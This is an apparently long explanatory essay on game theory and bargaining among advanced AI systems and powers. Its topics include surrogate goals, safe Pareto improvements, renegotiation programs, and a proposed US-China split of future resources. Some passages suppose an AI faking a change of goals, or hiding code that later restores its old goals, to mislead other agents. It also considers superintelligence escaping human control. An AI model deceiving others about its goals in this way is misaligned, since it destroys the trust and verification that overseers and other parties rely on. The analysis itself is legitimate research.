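AI systems might decide to change their goals without any instruction from an owner. A system whose goal is to make paperclips will usually keep that goal, because it will judge any new one by how many paperclips would result. But Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that it could still gain by changing its goal if other agents could at least partly observe the change and would then treat it better. The argument applies mainly to a world with several powers, because a system far more powerful than all others would have little reason to change.

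Their remedy for blackmail is for the system to make itself hate giving in. If blackmailers believed in the change, they would probably leave the system alone. A surrogate goal instead leaves extortion as profitable as before but removes the harm when a threat fails.

Like a law against threats, this remedy needs a precise definition of blackmail. Miller and colleagues compare a negotiator who refuses to accept less than $80 out of $100 with a barista who won't hand over a latte for less than $3.95. A system with too broad a definition might refuse to trade.

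The same paper describes a trick that resembles a surrogate goal. A system that wants paperclips of any colour expects to meet enemies, so it makes itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal. Baumann considers a similar idea, in which carrying out the threat would produce something close to the target's ideal outcome, but thinks it is especially fragile.

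Any system that can rewrite its goals will also find it harder to earn trust, because it would do even better by only pretending to change them, or by hiding a program that later restored the old ones. Other agents would know this and look for evidence that is hard to fake.

Repeated goal changes can also go badly wrong. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer that allies with a thumbtack maximizer, and each agrees to value both goods equally. A powerful third system that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because, by their new standards, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The first system has now voluntarily come to detest paperclips, the only thing it originally wanted. It could have prevented this by committing, when it first changed its goal, to reject any later change that would be a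 loss by its original goal.

Yudkowsky raises a related objection to surrogate goals. An agent that truly minds burned money has a reason to protect that goal with a second surrogate goal, or to delete it so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann replies that the agent could also value keeping its goals as they are. An agent that follows updateless decision theory might not need to change its goals, since it could follow a policy of taking surrogate threats seriously.

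Baumann also suggests that an AI system could combine a surrogate goal with a policy of refusing threats, as long as it adopts the surrogate goal first. Threateners who wanted to punish it for refusing would then aim at the surrogate goal. Refusing might save some of the resources that an AI with only a surrogate goal could lose to extortion.

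## A negotiation with a doomsday device, and ways to make failure less costly

A surrogate goal protects one party when a threat against it fails. Two parties can also agree beforehand on a less destructive outcome in case their talks fail. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, A and B are negotiating over the values of a future superintelligence, and each will try to take over by force if they don't agree. Each submits a program to a central server to bargain on its behalf. A's program demands a 50 per cent share in the superintelligence's values whatever happens. B's program demands 80 per cent and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 per cent, so the device goes off.

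The two sides could avoid this with renegotiation programs. Each program checks whether the other side's is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, the program does what its owner originally planned. If it is, the program still makes its original demand, but if the talks fail, it proposes a less destructive outcome and carries it out if the other program proposes the same one. Here A still demands 50 per cent and B 80. When the talks fail, both propose to attempt a takeover without any doomsday device.

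Suppose full control is worth 100 to either side and setting off the device is worth −100 to each. In a takeover attempt, A would win with probability 0.4, and the fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 10.

| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts B's demand | 20 | 80 |
| B accepts A's demand | 50 | 50 |
| Talks fail, original programs | −100 | −100 |
| Talks fail, renegotiation programs | 30 | 50 |

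If the talks fail, both are far better off than if B had kept the device, though neither has lowered its demand. B gives up the device only against a rival with a matching program, so a rival without that program still faces the device.

### Fighting the war on a computer

The takeover attempt still wastes 20 units. The two sides could save these too by agreeing to honour the result of a simulated war. They would bargain as they had planned and run the simulation only if they failed to agree. A simpler version is a lottery like Powell's, with the same odds as the war. A would average 40 units and B 60.

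As with Powell's lottery, the agreement has to bind the loser. If the two sides can divide the prize, they could avoid this problem by splitting it 40 to 60 instead.

The Center mentions two historical precedents but warns that the comparison has limits. One is single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies. The other is "counting coup", in which Native American warriors of the Great Plains could win honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him.

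### Better off whatever they would have done

Renegotiation and simulated war are both safe Pareto improvements. They are "safe" because they leave nobody worse off, whatever the parties would otherwise have done.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the formal definition with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert full of oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgement it trusts. A commission can demand the desert or yield it, and can raise an army or not. Raising an army is better whatever the other country does, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. By default, then, both countries arm and face these payoffs, with Aliceland's first:

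| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland yields** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country had an army, the payoffs would be the same, except that if both demanded the desert, each would get 1 instead of the −3 it gets from war. The parliaments therefore tell their commissions to raise no army, and to treat the outcome where both demand the desert as if it were as bad as war. The commissions face the same choice as before, so they should demand the desert in exactly the same cases, but if both demand it, there is no war. Each parliament's instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one, since otherwise an armed country could exploit an unarmed one.

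To state the definition, let G be the original game and G′ the changed one. Let Π(G) be the outcome that the representatives would reach in G, and let *u* be a party's own valuation of an outcome, not the one it gives its representative. G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if, for every party,

**u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G)) with certainty**

The argument assumes two things about the representatives. First, they never choose an option that is worse than some other option no matter what the other side does, and removing such options doesn't change their behaviour. Second, they make matching choices in games with the same structure, meaning games where you can turn one into the other by renaming the options, multiplying each party's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant.

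The parties don't need to agree on what is fair. Suppose each parliament expects its own commission to win the desert, which is worth 2. Neither would then accept an even split, worth 1 to each, and no split could give both of them 2. They can still agree on the new instructions, because a country that would have got 2 still gets 2, and only the war changes.

They also don't need to agree on how likely war is. If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's average rises from 0.75 to 1. If both commissions are certain to demand it, the average rises from −3 to 1.

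One party can sometimes make such a change alone, as with a surrogate goal. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two robots that share a resource. The second robot wastes effort guarding it because the first has an incentive to steal. If the first robot's owner commits it to not stealing, the second can stop guarding, and both owners gain.

### Agreeing on a game instead of a result

The desert agreement works only if each country believes that the other's commission really dislikes a harmless clash as much as a war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, point out that checking this takes a great deal of insight into how the commission makes decisions. Checking seems impossible when the people with a stake in the outcome decide for themselves.

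Their alternative is a token game. The parties write their moves on paper and reveal them at the same time. The moves do nothing by themselves, but the parties have already committed to a particular real action for each combination of moves. Anyone can check afterwards whether they took that action, so a court or the fear of a bad reputation could enforce the agreement.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) illustrate this with "Chicken with Concede" in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. As in ordinary Chicken, each player can dare or swerve, but Player 2 can also concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 always does better by swerving, so it never concedes in the original game. But 8 is a higher total than any other outcome gives, and the players can share it if they can pay each other.

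Their token game turns each original payoff *v* into

**0.5v + 2.5**

| Moves on paper | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the players then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Only Player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays it 3 |
| Only Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays it 5 |
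| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays it 4 |

A player who expected to win by daring still gets 5, so it has no reason to object. The other player gets 3 instead of 1.

The players keep some risk of a real collision because, if daring together gave each of them 4, daring would be better than swerving whatever the other did, and both would always dare. The formula avoids this by halving every difference between a player's payoffs, which leaves daring exactly as tempting as before. In the mixed equilibrium, each player dares one time in six in both games, and its average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83.

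The desert agreement could make a clash harmless because the commissions still believed they had something to lose, but parties that act for themselves must still have something real to lose.

### Payments and outside bettors

Payments can help even in games where neither player has an extra option like conceding. Suppose in ordinary Chicken, Player 1 gets 6 by daring alone and Player 2 gets 5. With payments, the players can turn each of Player 1's payoffs *v* into 0.8*v* + 1.2, which reduces its loss in a collision from 9 to 6. Player 2's payoffs stay the same, so only Player 1 gains.

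If each player would get 5 by daring alone, payments achieve nothing, because every outcome except a collision then gives the players a total of 6, and no agreement can raise that. A formula of this kind that leaves those payoffs unchanged must also leave the collision at −9.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's solution for such games is for the players to sell a bet to an outsider. The players promise that if both write "dare", they will actually swerve and then pay the outsider 24 between them. Each gets 3 from swerving and pays 12, ending with −9, as if they had collided. Otherwise, the outsider receives nothing. If the outsider expects each player to dare one time in six, the chance that both do is 1 in 36, and the promise is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a unit. The players sell it for that amount, which they split and keep whatever happens. Their combined average rises from 5.33 to 6, the most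 they can get in this game.

The bet is an insurance policy in reverse, since the players receive a fixed sum first and pay out if things go badly. To keep the bet from changing how they play, the players must not commit to a strategy before they sell it, because they could raise its price by making a clash more likely. The outsider who buys it must have no influence over them, and the price should stay hidden until they have played.

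These conditions would be hard to meet in a dispute between superintelligences. Every outsider may have a stake in the result, or the neutral ones may be too weak to collect the debt. Two pairs of rivals in separate disputes could instead swap promises, which would work even if nobody could estimate the odds. But a party can't hand over more than it owns, so no payment could substitute for a war that would be far worse for it than owning nothing.

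### How often improvements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld searched for safe Pareto improvements in 350,000 random two-player games with three to nine options per player. The table gives the percentage of games in which they found one.

| Method | Any improvement | Only one player can gain | Both can gain and prefer the same improvement | Both can gain but prefer different ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
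| Agreeing on one fixed result | 7.5 | 0 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| Giving representatives different goals | 6.4 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| Token game | 9.0 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Token game, players can destroy some of their own payoff | 10.6 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Token game with payments | 46.3 | 33.0 | 4.9 | 8.4 |

Payments make improvements about five times as common, but in most of the additional games only one player can gain. The other player loses nothing, but has no reason of its own to agree and might demand a fee. Payments also make it harder to choose among improvements. When both players can gain, they prefer different ones in about 63 per cent of games with payments, compared with 3 per cent when they give their representatives different goals.

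These percentages are weak evidence of how often improvements would exist in real disputes, because the random games weren't designed to include a war that both sides want to avoid. The bet with an outsider is possible in almost any game in which some outcomes waste value, if somebody will buy it. Renegotiation also needs only an outcome that both sides prefer to the one they would otherwise reach. It doesn't have to transform all the payoffs by one formula, but it must ensure in some other way that the parties don't change their demands.

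### When each side would choose to take part

Parties may fail to reach an agreement that would help them all if each fears that offering it will weaken its position. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study this problem for parties whose programs can read each other's code. Each party has its own, possibly wrong, beliefs about which programs the others will submit.

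They first prove that a party does at least as well, by its own estimate, if it turns its program into a renegotiation program. The proof assumes the party is certain that nobody will punish it for this. Both programs do what they would have done anyway unless the two sides' proposals match, in which case the result is at least as good for both sides.

The proposals might not match, though. In the doomsday example, B might propose a takeover contest in which it gets a head start. The parties could then disagree about how to make failure less costly, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve it by letting each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other side's program. If the sets overlap, a rule chosen beforehand picks an outcome from the overlap.

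Their main result is that, under similar beliefs, parties prefer programs that guarantee each of them at least the payoff of its worst efficient deal. A deal is efficient if no other outcome is better for one side without being worse for the other. When two parties divide a resource, the worst efficient deal for either is usually to concede everything.

In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. Giving in would be worth 1 to either owner, so the result guarantees each of them 1. The assistants could reach that outcome by falling back on the third slot.

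The guaranteed fallback is worth no more to a side than giving in, because a more generous one would reward stubbornness. If one side guaranteed an outcome worth 2 to its opponent, the opponent could refuse everything else and wait for it.

In the doomsday example, if A concedes everything, B controls the entire future. If B is indifferent to A's values, this is worth about 0 to A, which is much better than −100. But if B would fill the future with things that A considers terrible, even this guaranteed result could be worse for A than an empty future.

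### Parties that ask for more because they feel insured

A safe Pareto improvement leaves everyone at least as well off if the parties' original demands stay the same, but they could demand more if they expect failure to do less harm.

In the earlier game, where two systems each demand 60 or 40 units, agreeing to replace war with a milder fallback can leave both worse off. If war is worth −200 to each side, each demands 60 only 4 per cent of the time in equilibrium and averages 49.6. Suppose they agree on a fallback that gives each of them 40, the same as giving in. If their demands didn't change, each would average almost 50. But demanding 60 is now never worse than demanding 40 and usually better, so both may always demand 60 and get only 40 each.

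The fallback is much more useful if the parties would otherwise have gone to war by mistake. If both demand 60 because they underestimate how often their rival does, the fallback gives each of them 40 instead of −200.

A party may therefore take part only if its rival promises not to raise its demands in response. The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two versions of this promise. Under participation independence, a party demands what it would have demanded if its rival had not taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that its rival would not take part. A party that demands 60 per cent from everyone, but would have demanded 50 if it had known that its rival would not take part, keeps the first promise but breaks the second. It is an open question which promise rivals would insist on.

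Neither promise binds a party that stays out. B might refuse to take part and demand more from A because A seems eager to avoid conflict. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that A doesn't expect this. One argument for the assumption is that B would lose the fallback by refusing. But B might base its demand simply on whether A uses such programs.

The Center also reports a flaw in the program behind the main result. The program offers the fallback to any rival with the same type of program, so a rival can renegotiate more aggressively with little to lose. Making the offer conditional would probably fix this, though the Center hasn't yet confirmed it formally.

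### Why extortion remains

If demands have to stay the same, concessions must stay the same too. Suppose A's original program in the doomsday example gives in to B's demand 90 per cent of the time.

| | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| The device is armed and A gives in 90% of the time | 8 | 62 |
| The device is replaced by a contest and A still gives in 90% of the time | 21 | 77 |
| The device is replaced by a contest and A never gives in | 30 | 50 |

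Without the device, A would rather fight for an average of 30 than accept 20. But B would then average 50, less than the 62 it gets by keeping the device armed, so B would refuse the agreement. B has reason to agree if A gives in as often as before. B would then still get its 80 per cent nine times out of ten, because of a device it will never set off.

In the formula for the value of a share, these agreements can reduce war losses, *w*, and executed threats, *h*, but not extortion, *e*. The earlier party with a share of 0.30 and a harm ratio of 30 had a share worth −0.057. Removing all war and executed threats would raise this to 0.27, or to only 0.03 if extortion took nine tenths of the share instead of one tenth. A party that always gives in gains nothing from making failure less destructive, because its talks never fail.

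### Checking what a rival would have done

To know that A hasn't raised its demand, B must know what A would have demanded if B had refused to take part. B can't learn this just by watching A demand 50 per cent. If A has submitted a program, B can work out how it would respond to different rivals, but B has nothing comparable to examine if A's leaders made the decision in a meeting.

The Center is looking into whether surrogate goals could make this easier. If A gives its AI a surrogate goal and leaves all the bargaining to the AI, B may need to verify only the new goal. Token games need even less inspection, since the parties can check each other's actions afterwards. But they rely on people treating two games with the same structure alike, and a party that finds the new game less frightening might play it differently.

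### A gap in the justification

Oesterheld has pointed out a different problem, which the Center on Long-Term Risk calls the justification gap. The argument about the desert shows only that the new instructions are better than telling the commissions to play the original game, not that they are better than everything else a parliament could do. If Aliceland believed that Bobbesia would yield to an irrevocable order to send the army, it would expect a payoff of 2 from giving that order. It might then prefer the order both to trusting its commission and to the new instructions.

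DiGiovanni and colleagues' approach may close the gap, because renegotiation can start from any program. Aliceland could keep its irrevocable order but add that, if Bobbesia gives the same order and has a matching program, the two countries will hold a lottery instead of fighting. The parties could also adopt the improvement first and decide on other commitments afterwards, but this works only if they think of it in time.

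### Ruling out these agreements too early

In the doomsday example, A planned to demand 50 per cent no matter what. If A had permanently bound a successor to that plan before anybody suggested renegotiation, the successor could not have matched B's proposal of a less destructive contest, and the device would have gone off. A could have made an exception for a safer way to fail while keeping its full demand.

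The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but is not overwhelmingly confident. Early systems, or the people in charge of them, might rush into crude commitments or remove a rival's reason to take part. War might also begin before an agreement is in place. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni likewise calls these improvements the closest thing to a guarantee that greater ability will solve bargaining problems, but "not a slam dunk".

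The order of commitments could matter for renegotiation, as it does for surrogate goals. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the parties commit independently. Unpublished work at the Center suggests that their main argument doesn't depend on this assumption. If it does, a party that commits second could find that its rival no longer has a reason to agree.

The Center hopes to give AI developers a short checklist of decisions that could rule out these agreements. It warns that such advice could backfire, for instance by making AI systems so reluctant to commit that they delay the commitments these agreements need.

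## A proposed split of future resources between the United States and China

Two rivals could agree on their shares before either is strong enough to refuse, instead of trying to make failed talks less harmful. In March 2026, Fin Moorhouse of Forethought proposed that the United States and China agree on a fixed division of future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise win. They would make the agreement before or early in an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI progress in which one power might gain a decisive strategic advantage.

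### A certain half or an even chance of everything

In Moorhouse's example, each power now controls 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one will end up with 10,000 units and the other will fall to 1, with an even chance of either winning. A deal would give each power 5,000.

Moorhouse assumes that both powers care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The value of *x* units is therefore the base-10 logarithm of *x*. Victory scores 4 and defeat scores 0, so the gamble averages 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units, and the deal offers fifty times that many. Any split that gives each power more than 100 units is better for both than racing, which leaves 9,800 units to bargain over.

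On this scale, a power that already has half of everything gains only 0.3 points by taking the other half, but loses 3.7 points if it falls to 1 unit. The case for the deal therefore depends heavily on how much the loser would have left. If the winner left the loser 1,000 units instead of 1, the gamble would be worth about 3,160 units.

### How much conflict the deal can survive

Moorhouse's figures leave out any conflict between the two powers after they make the deal. The calculations in this part, which are not Moorhouse's, include it.

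If conflict destroys some of a power's 5,000 units, a power with logarithmic values still prefers the deal until the loss reaches 98 per cent, leaving 100 units. If conflict instead either does no damage or reduces the power to 1 unit, the deal is better until the chance of that collapse passes about 46 per cent.

The table also covers a less cautious power, which values resources by their square root, and a power with linear values.

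| How the power values resources | Certain amount worth as much as the gamble | Loss of its share at which the deal stops being better | Chance of falling to 1 unit at which the deal stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 100 | 98% | 46% |
| Square root | 2,550 | 49% | 29% |
| Linear | 5,000.5 | None | None |

For the linear power, the gamble is worth half a unit more than the deal even without conflict, because the loser keeps 1 unit on top of the winner's 10,000. Any conflict lowers the deal's value further. But a race can be destructive too. If racing used up a tenth of the winner's prize, the gamble would be worth only 4,500.5, and the linear power could accept a deal worth as little as that.

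It is hard to say which row describes a real state. A government that mainly wants its citizens to be safe and prosperous may be close to the logarithmic row. But Forethought has suggested elsewhere that people with linear values may come to direct most resources. If they do, a state's values could become more linear over time, and the people bound by the deal could come to see it as a mistake.

These figures leave out threats against what a party values. A logarithm of resources counts only what the party holds, so it can't represent a future in which others fill their own territory with things the party abhors. Leaving out threats makes the deal look better compared with the gamble, because a power that won everything would have no rival left to threaten it. If all resources are worth 1 to a linear power, half of them are worth 0.5. This falls to 0.4 if the harm ratio is 10 and executed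 threats use one per cent of all resources. The gamble is still worth about 0.5 if the other power would do no harm after winning, and less if it would.

### Uneven odds

The deal is less attractive to a power that expects to win the race. The table again uses logarithmic values. Moorhouse calculated the surplus, which is what remains of the 10,000 units after each power has just enough to be indifferent between the deal and the race. This report adds the last column.

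| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite will accept | Surplus | Loss to conflict at which it rejects an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 98% | 98% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 60% | 20% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 37% | Rejects it anyway |
| 99% | 9,120 | 9% | Rejects it anyway |

Without conflict, both powers prefer an even split to a race if each has at least about an 8 per cent chance of winning. A small amount of expected conflict matters much more to a strong favourite than to a power facing even odds.

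Moorhouse also assumes that the powers agree about the odds, but this assumption matters less with logarithmic values than it did in the earlier model of war. If each power put its own chance of winning at 90 per cent, each would want at least 3,981 units, and the two demands could both be met from the 10,000 available. At 95 per cent each, the demands would exceed the total. Two powers with linear values would fail to agree at only 51 per cent each.

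Confidence about winning is an obstacle to such a split. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that President Trump's belief in an American lead makes him more willing to hold talks on AI safety. The same belief should make him less willing to give up half of the future. Chan considers a grand bargain or an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". On 20 November 2026, after meeting President Xi, Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would be or when negotiations would take place, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

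### Why Moorhouse wants an early deal

A deal is possible only while both powers might still lose. Moorhouse shows that the surplus from a deal can be expected to shrink as the two powers learn more about who is ahead. If the odds are even today and later become 90 to 10 for either side, the surplus will fall from 98 to 60 per cent.

The argument also holds if one power is already ahead, though the leader then has some reason to wait. Suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and that the powers always divide the surplus equally. A deal today would give the United States about 5,790 units and China 4,210. If they wait, the American chance will become either 99 or 61 per cent, with equal probability. Waiting is worth as much to the United States as a guaranteed 7,000 units, but to China it is worth only about 1,470. China could therefore offer the United States 7,500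 units now and keep 2,500, and both would be better off than if they waited.

A later shift in power could tempt whichever side pulls ahead to break an early deal. Governments would also be making a hasty commitment about resources they barely understand. Moorhouse suggests that parties could agree to void a deal if a chosen future AI model judges that they were unwise to make it. Between great powers, this would require the side that benefited from the deal to accept the ruling.

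In the comments on a summary of the proposal by Forethought and finm (2026), in *[Linkpost] Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests that the parties could go further by agreeing only on general principles of exchange and leaving the terms to wiser people and AI systems later. He suspects wise deals would look quite different from anything Moorhouse describes. Vague terms reduce the danger of locking in a mistake, but they give the side that becomes stronger more room to interpret them in its own favour.

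### How patience helps enforcement and delays agreement

According to a standard argument, states keep their agreements if they care enough about the future, because a state that cheats loses the benefits of later cooperation. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts this but adds that states must first agree on terms, and that a long future gives them a reason to hold out for better ones.

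In his model, two states choose between two possible agreements, one better for each side. Each holds out until one gives in. They then carry out the agreement, and if either is caught cheating, they never cooperate again. A state keeps the agreement if

**r × Δ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)]**

Here *z* is what the state gets each year from the agreement, *a* is what it gets each year while cheating undetected, and *c* is its yearly loss when neither side cooperates. Δ is the time it takes to detect cheating and respond. The discount rate, *r*, is lower for a more patient state.

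Suppose the two possible agreements are splits of 60 to 40 and 40 to 60, so *z* is 0.4 for whichever side gives in. Let *a* be 2 and *c* be 0.5 for both sides. The table shows how slow detection can be before the side that gives in prefers to cheat, and how long the two sides hold out on average if neither gives in immediately.

| Discount rate per year | Longest detection time at which the agreement holds | Average time before one side gives in |
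|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 1% | 45 years | 11 years |
| 0.1% | 446 years | 111 years |

If the parties are ten times more patient, the agreement can hold even when violations take ten times longer to detect, but the delay before they reach it is also ten times longer. Very patient AI systems could therefore find an agreement about the distant future easy to enforce but hard to reach.

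The result on delay may not carry over fully to a division of resources. Resources can be split in many ways, and in standard models where each side knows what the other wants and either can propose any split, the sides agree immediately. Fearon argues that long delays are still possible if the sides have private information, because a tough negotiator proves that it is tough by holding out. Two powers racing towards superintelligence also have a reason to hurry that the patient states in Fearon's model lack, since either power could lose everything while they negotiate.

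A power that expects its position to improve may hold out anyway. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote in a memo that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military production forever, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon reads the memo as a decision to bear the cost of an arms race in the hope that the other side would give in first.

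The enforcement result needs a larger correction because its formula assumes that the victim can still retaliate after discovering the cheating. If a secret AI project could give one power a decisive strategic advantage in two years, the other would have to discover and stop it before then, however patient both governments were.

Fearon's history of arms control suggests that monitoring has to come before serious bargaining. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections because it expected the inspectors to spy, and Dulles, the US secretary of state, used the talks mainly for propaganda. In 1963 the two sides agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each could easily detect, and satellites later made it possible to negotiate limits on missiles. Once monitoring worked, they argued mainly over which missiles to count and how many each side could have.

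### Ways to enforce the split

No court could force the United States or China to keep a deal to split future resources. Sanctions and a bad reputation can discourage ordinary cheating, but they would not matter to a power that could take everything by breaking the deal.

Moorhouse's first suggestion is **balanced growth**. The powers would expand in step, keeping their agreed ratio, and each would answer the other's small violations with small punishments. This works only if each can observe the other's strength and no single violation can be decisive. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles so that each superpower stayed vulnerable to the other. By analogy, each power might deliberately leave its own AI systems open to being disabled by its rival. The main weakness is that a power might secretly build the technology it needed to break away. Vulnerability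 also makes extortion easier, because a power that can disable its rival's systems to punish cheating can also threaten to disable them to get a larger share.

**Staged renegotiation** would reduce how much each deal has to settle. A first agreement might cover only resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with a promise to negotiate again near the end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources would be worth. Fearon's model suggests that short agreements are easier to reach because less depends on the terms. But whichever power is stronger after 20 years can demand more, so both have a reason to race to be stronger by then. In Chupilkin's games between language models, a known final round led to war every time. If nearly all the value lies in other galaxies, a 20-year agreement would leave most of it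 undivided.

Each power could instead hand over part of its military to **AI systems bound to retaliate**, even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. Moorhouse compares this to Dead Hand, a Soviet system designed to allow a nuclear counterattack even if the country's leaders were dead. He expects AI to be less crude and to match the punishment to the violation. A power could also install a system that would damage its own side if that side broke the deal. In both cases, its rival would have to verify what the system would do, which might be as hard as detecting the violation.

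A system like this carries out threats by design, so a false alarm could lead to a war that neither government wanted. Payne's language models usually mistook their opponents' accidents for deliberate attacks. Current diplomacy is also moving away from such systems. In November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But retaliation that needs a person's approval is less certain, and a rival might gamble that the person would refuse.

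That understanding illustrates how far the two governments are from an enforceable deal. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in none of the written statements issued after the meeting. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The powers could also build **a joint enforcer**, an impartial military controlled by AI systems bound to uphold the agreement. In the past, a police force strong enough to control great powers would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Moorhouse hopes that jointly designed AI systems could be tamper-proof and easy for both sides to check, but nobody has tested this. The enforcer would have to be stronger than either power, so a hidden flaw would be very dangerous. The enforcer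 would also come close to being a singleton.

Whether an enforcer reduced the number of threats carried out would depend on its rules. If it protected only borders, Alice could still mistreat animals inside her territory to extort Bob. Moorhouse mentions that agreements could forbid using resources in ways that others consider seriously wrong. He also considers limiting early deals to ownership, which would make them easier to negotiate but would not address this danger.

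With **gradual merging**, the two powers would centralise functions that each now performs separately, until neither could easily manage without the other. Moorhouse's model is the European Union, whose members merged their trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies, partly to make war between them less thinkable. He also cites a proposal by Goldstein and Salib for rival powers to develop frontier AI together. A half-finished merger has risks. If one power ran the shared data centres and the other made the chips, each could threaten to cut the other off, and the one that could last longer alone would have the advantage.

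Moorhouse is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not, partly because the powers could use several methods together. He also points out that a deal can be worth making even if it might fail, though the acceptable risk depends on what failure would look like. The 46 per cent limit applies to a power that fears being reduced to 1 unit. If failure returned both powers to a race at even odds, the deal could never be worse than racing from the start. A power faces the greatest danger if it keeps the deal and becomes less vigilant while its rival cheats.

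### One superintelligence for both powers

Moorhouse thinks a future with two systems would be better than one under a single autocrat, who could impose narrow values on everybody and leave them nowhere else to go. Two systems would allow comparison, healthy competition and trade between people with different moral views.

OscarD, a commenter replying to Forethought and finm, worries more about what could go wrong between the two camps, such as war, threats and a wasteful race for the cosmos. He would prefer the United States and China to build one superintelligence together. In the simplest version, each country would have some influence in its "moral parliament", an internal procedure for weighing different values. He expects moral trade to be easier inside one agent that is uncertain about values than between two agents.

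In his preferred version, the powers would agree on some basic moral principles, or only on a process of moral reflection. They would train the system on both Western and Chinese texts and let it reach its own conclusions. Each government presumably believes its values are right, so each would expect the system to agree with it.

This could appeal even to powers with linear values. If each power thinks the system has an 80 per cent chance of adopting its values and using all 10,000 units to promote them, each expects about 8,000 units' worth of value. A guaranteed half, or an even chance of winning a race, is worth only about 5,000. But at least one power must be too optimistic, and it may realise this during training and try to withdraw. Each would also have a reason to bias the choice of texts and the rules for reflection towards its own views.

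OscarD adds that a joint project would end the race to build superintelligence, leave more time for safety work, and remove the need for a separate enforcer. He accepts that the idea is far outside what politicians would currently consider, but doubts that it is much less feasible than dividing the universe by treaty.

Another commenter, Will Aldred, points out that a merged civilisation could present a united front if it met an alien one. This matters most if military power grows faster than resources, which he thinks is more likely than not. If power grew with the square of resources, for example, each half would have only a quarter of the strength of the whole. An alien civilisation could then extort concessions from each half that it could not get from both together. An alliance might remove some of this disadvantage, but an outsider could try to break it by offering one half a separate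 peace.

Michael Dickens objects to a different part of the plan. If the two powers trusted each other enough to build a superintelligence together, he would much rather they agreed not to build one until there was broad consensus on how to do it safely. They could later decide what it should do. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, while Trump opposes any international regulation that would hold the technology back.

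Moorhouse's example can't settle this disagreement, because it assumes that whoever wins the race controls what it has built. If neither power builds superintelligence, each keeps its 10 units, which is worse than even the gamble on the logarithmic scale. But suppose there is a chance that superintelligence escapes all human control and leaves each power with 1 unit. Never building it would be better than racing if that chance were above 50 per cent, and better than an even split if it were above 73 per cent. Both thresholds would be lower if loss of control meant human extinction, which is surely worse than having 1 unit.

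Dickens also proposes a delay, not a permanent ban, so the powers could still divide the larger prize later. A delay that both could verify would also help with Moorhouse's main worry. The surplus shrinks because the powers find out who is winning, and a pause would make them find out more slowly.

### Whether merging removes threats

Once the two powers have merged their aims in a single system, neither has a separate army or territory with which to threaten the other. But they must first negotiate how much weight each side's values get, and threats can affect that negotiation as easily as one over stars. In the earlier example of the doomsday device, A received 75 of the 100 units instead of 50 because it could harm B while losing little itself. If those units stood for influence in a moral parliament, A would control three quarters of it without carrying out any threat.

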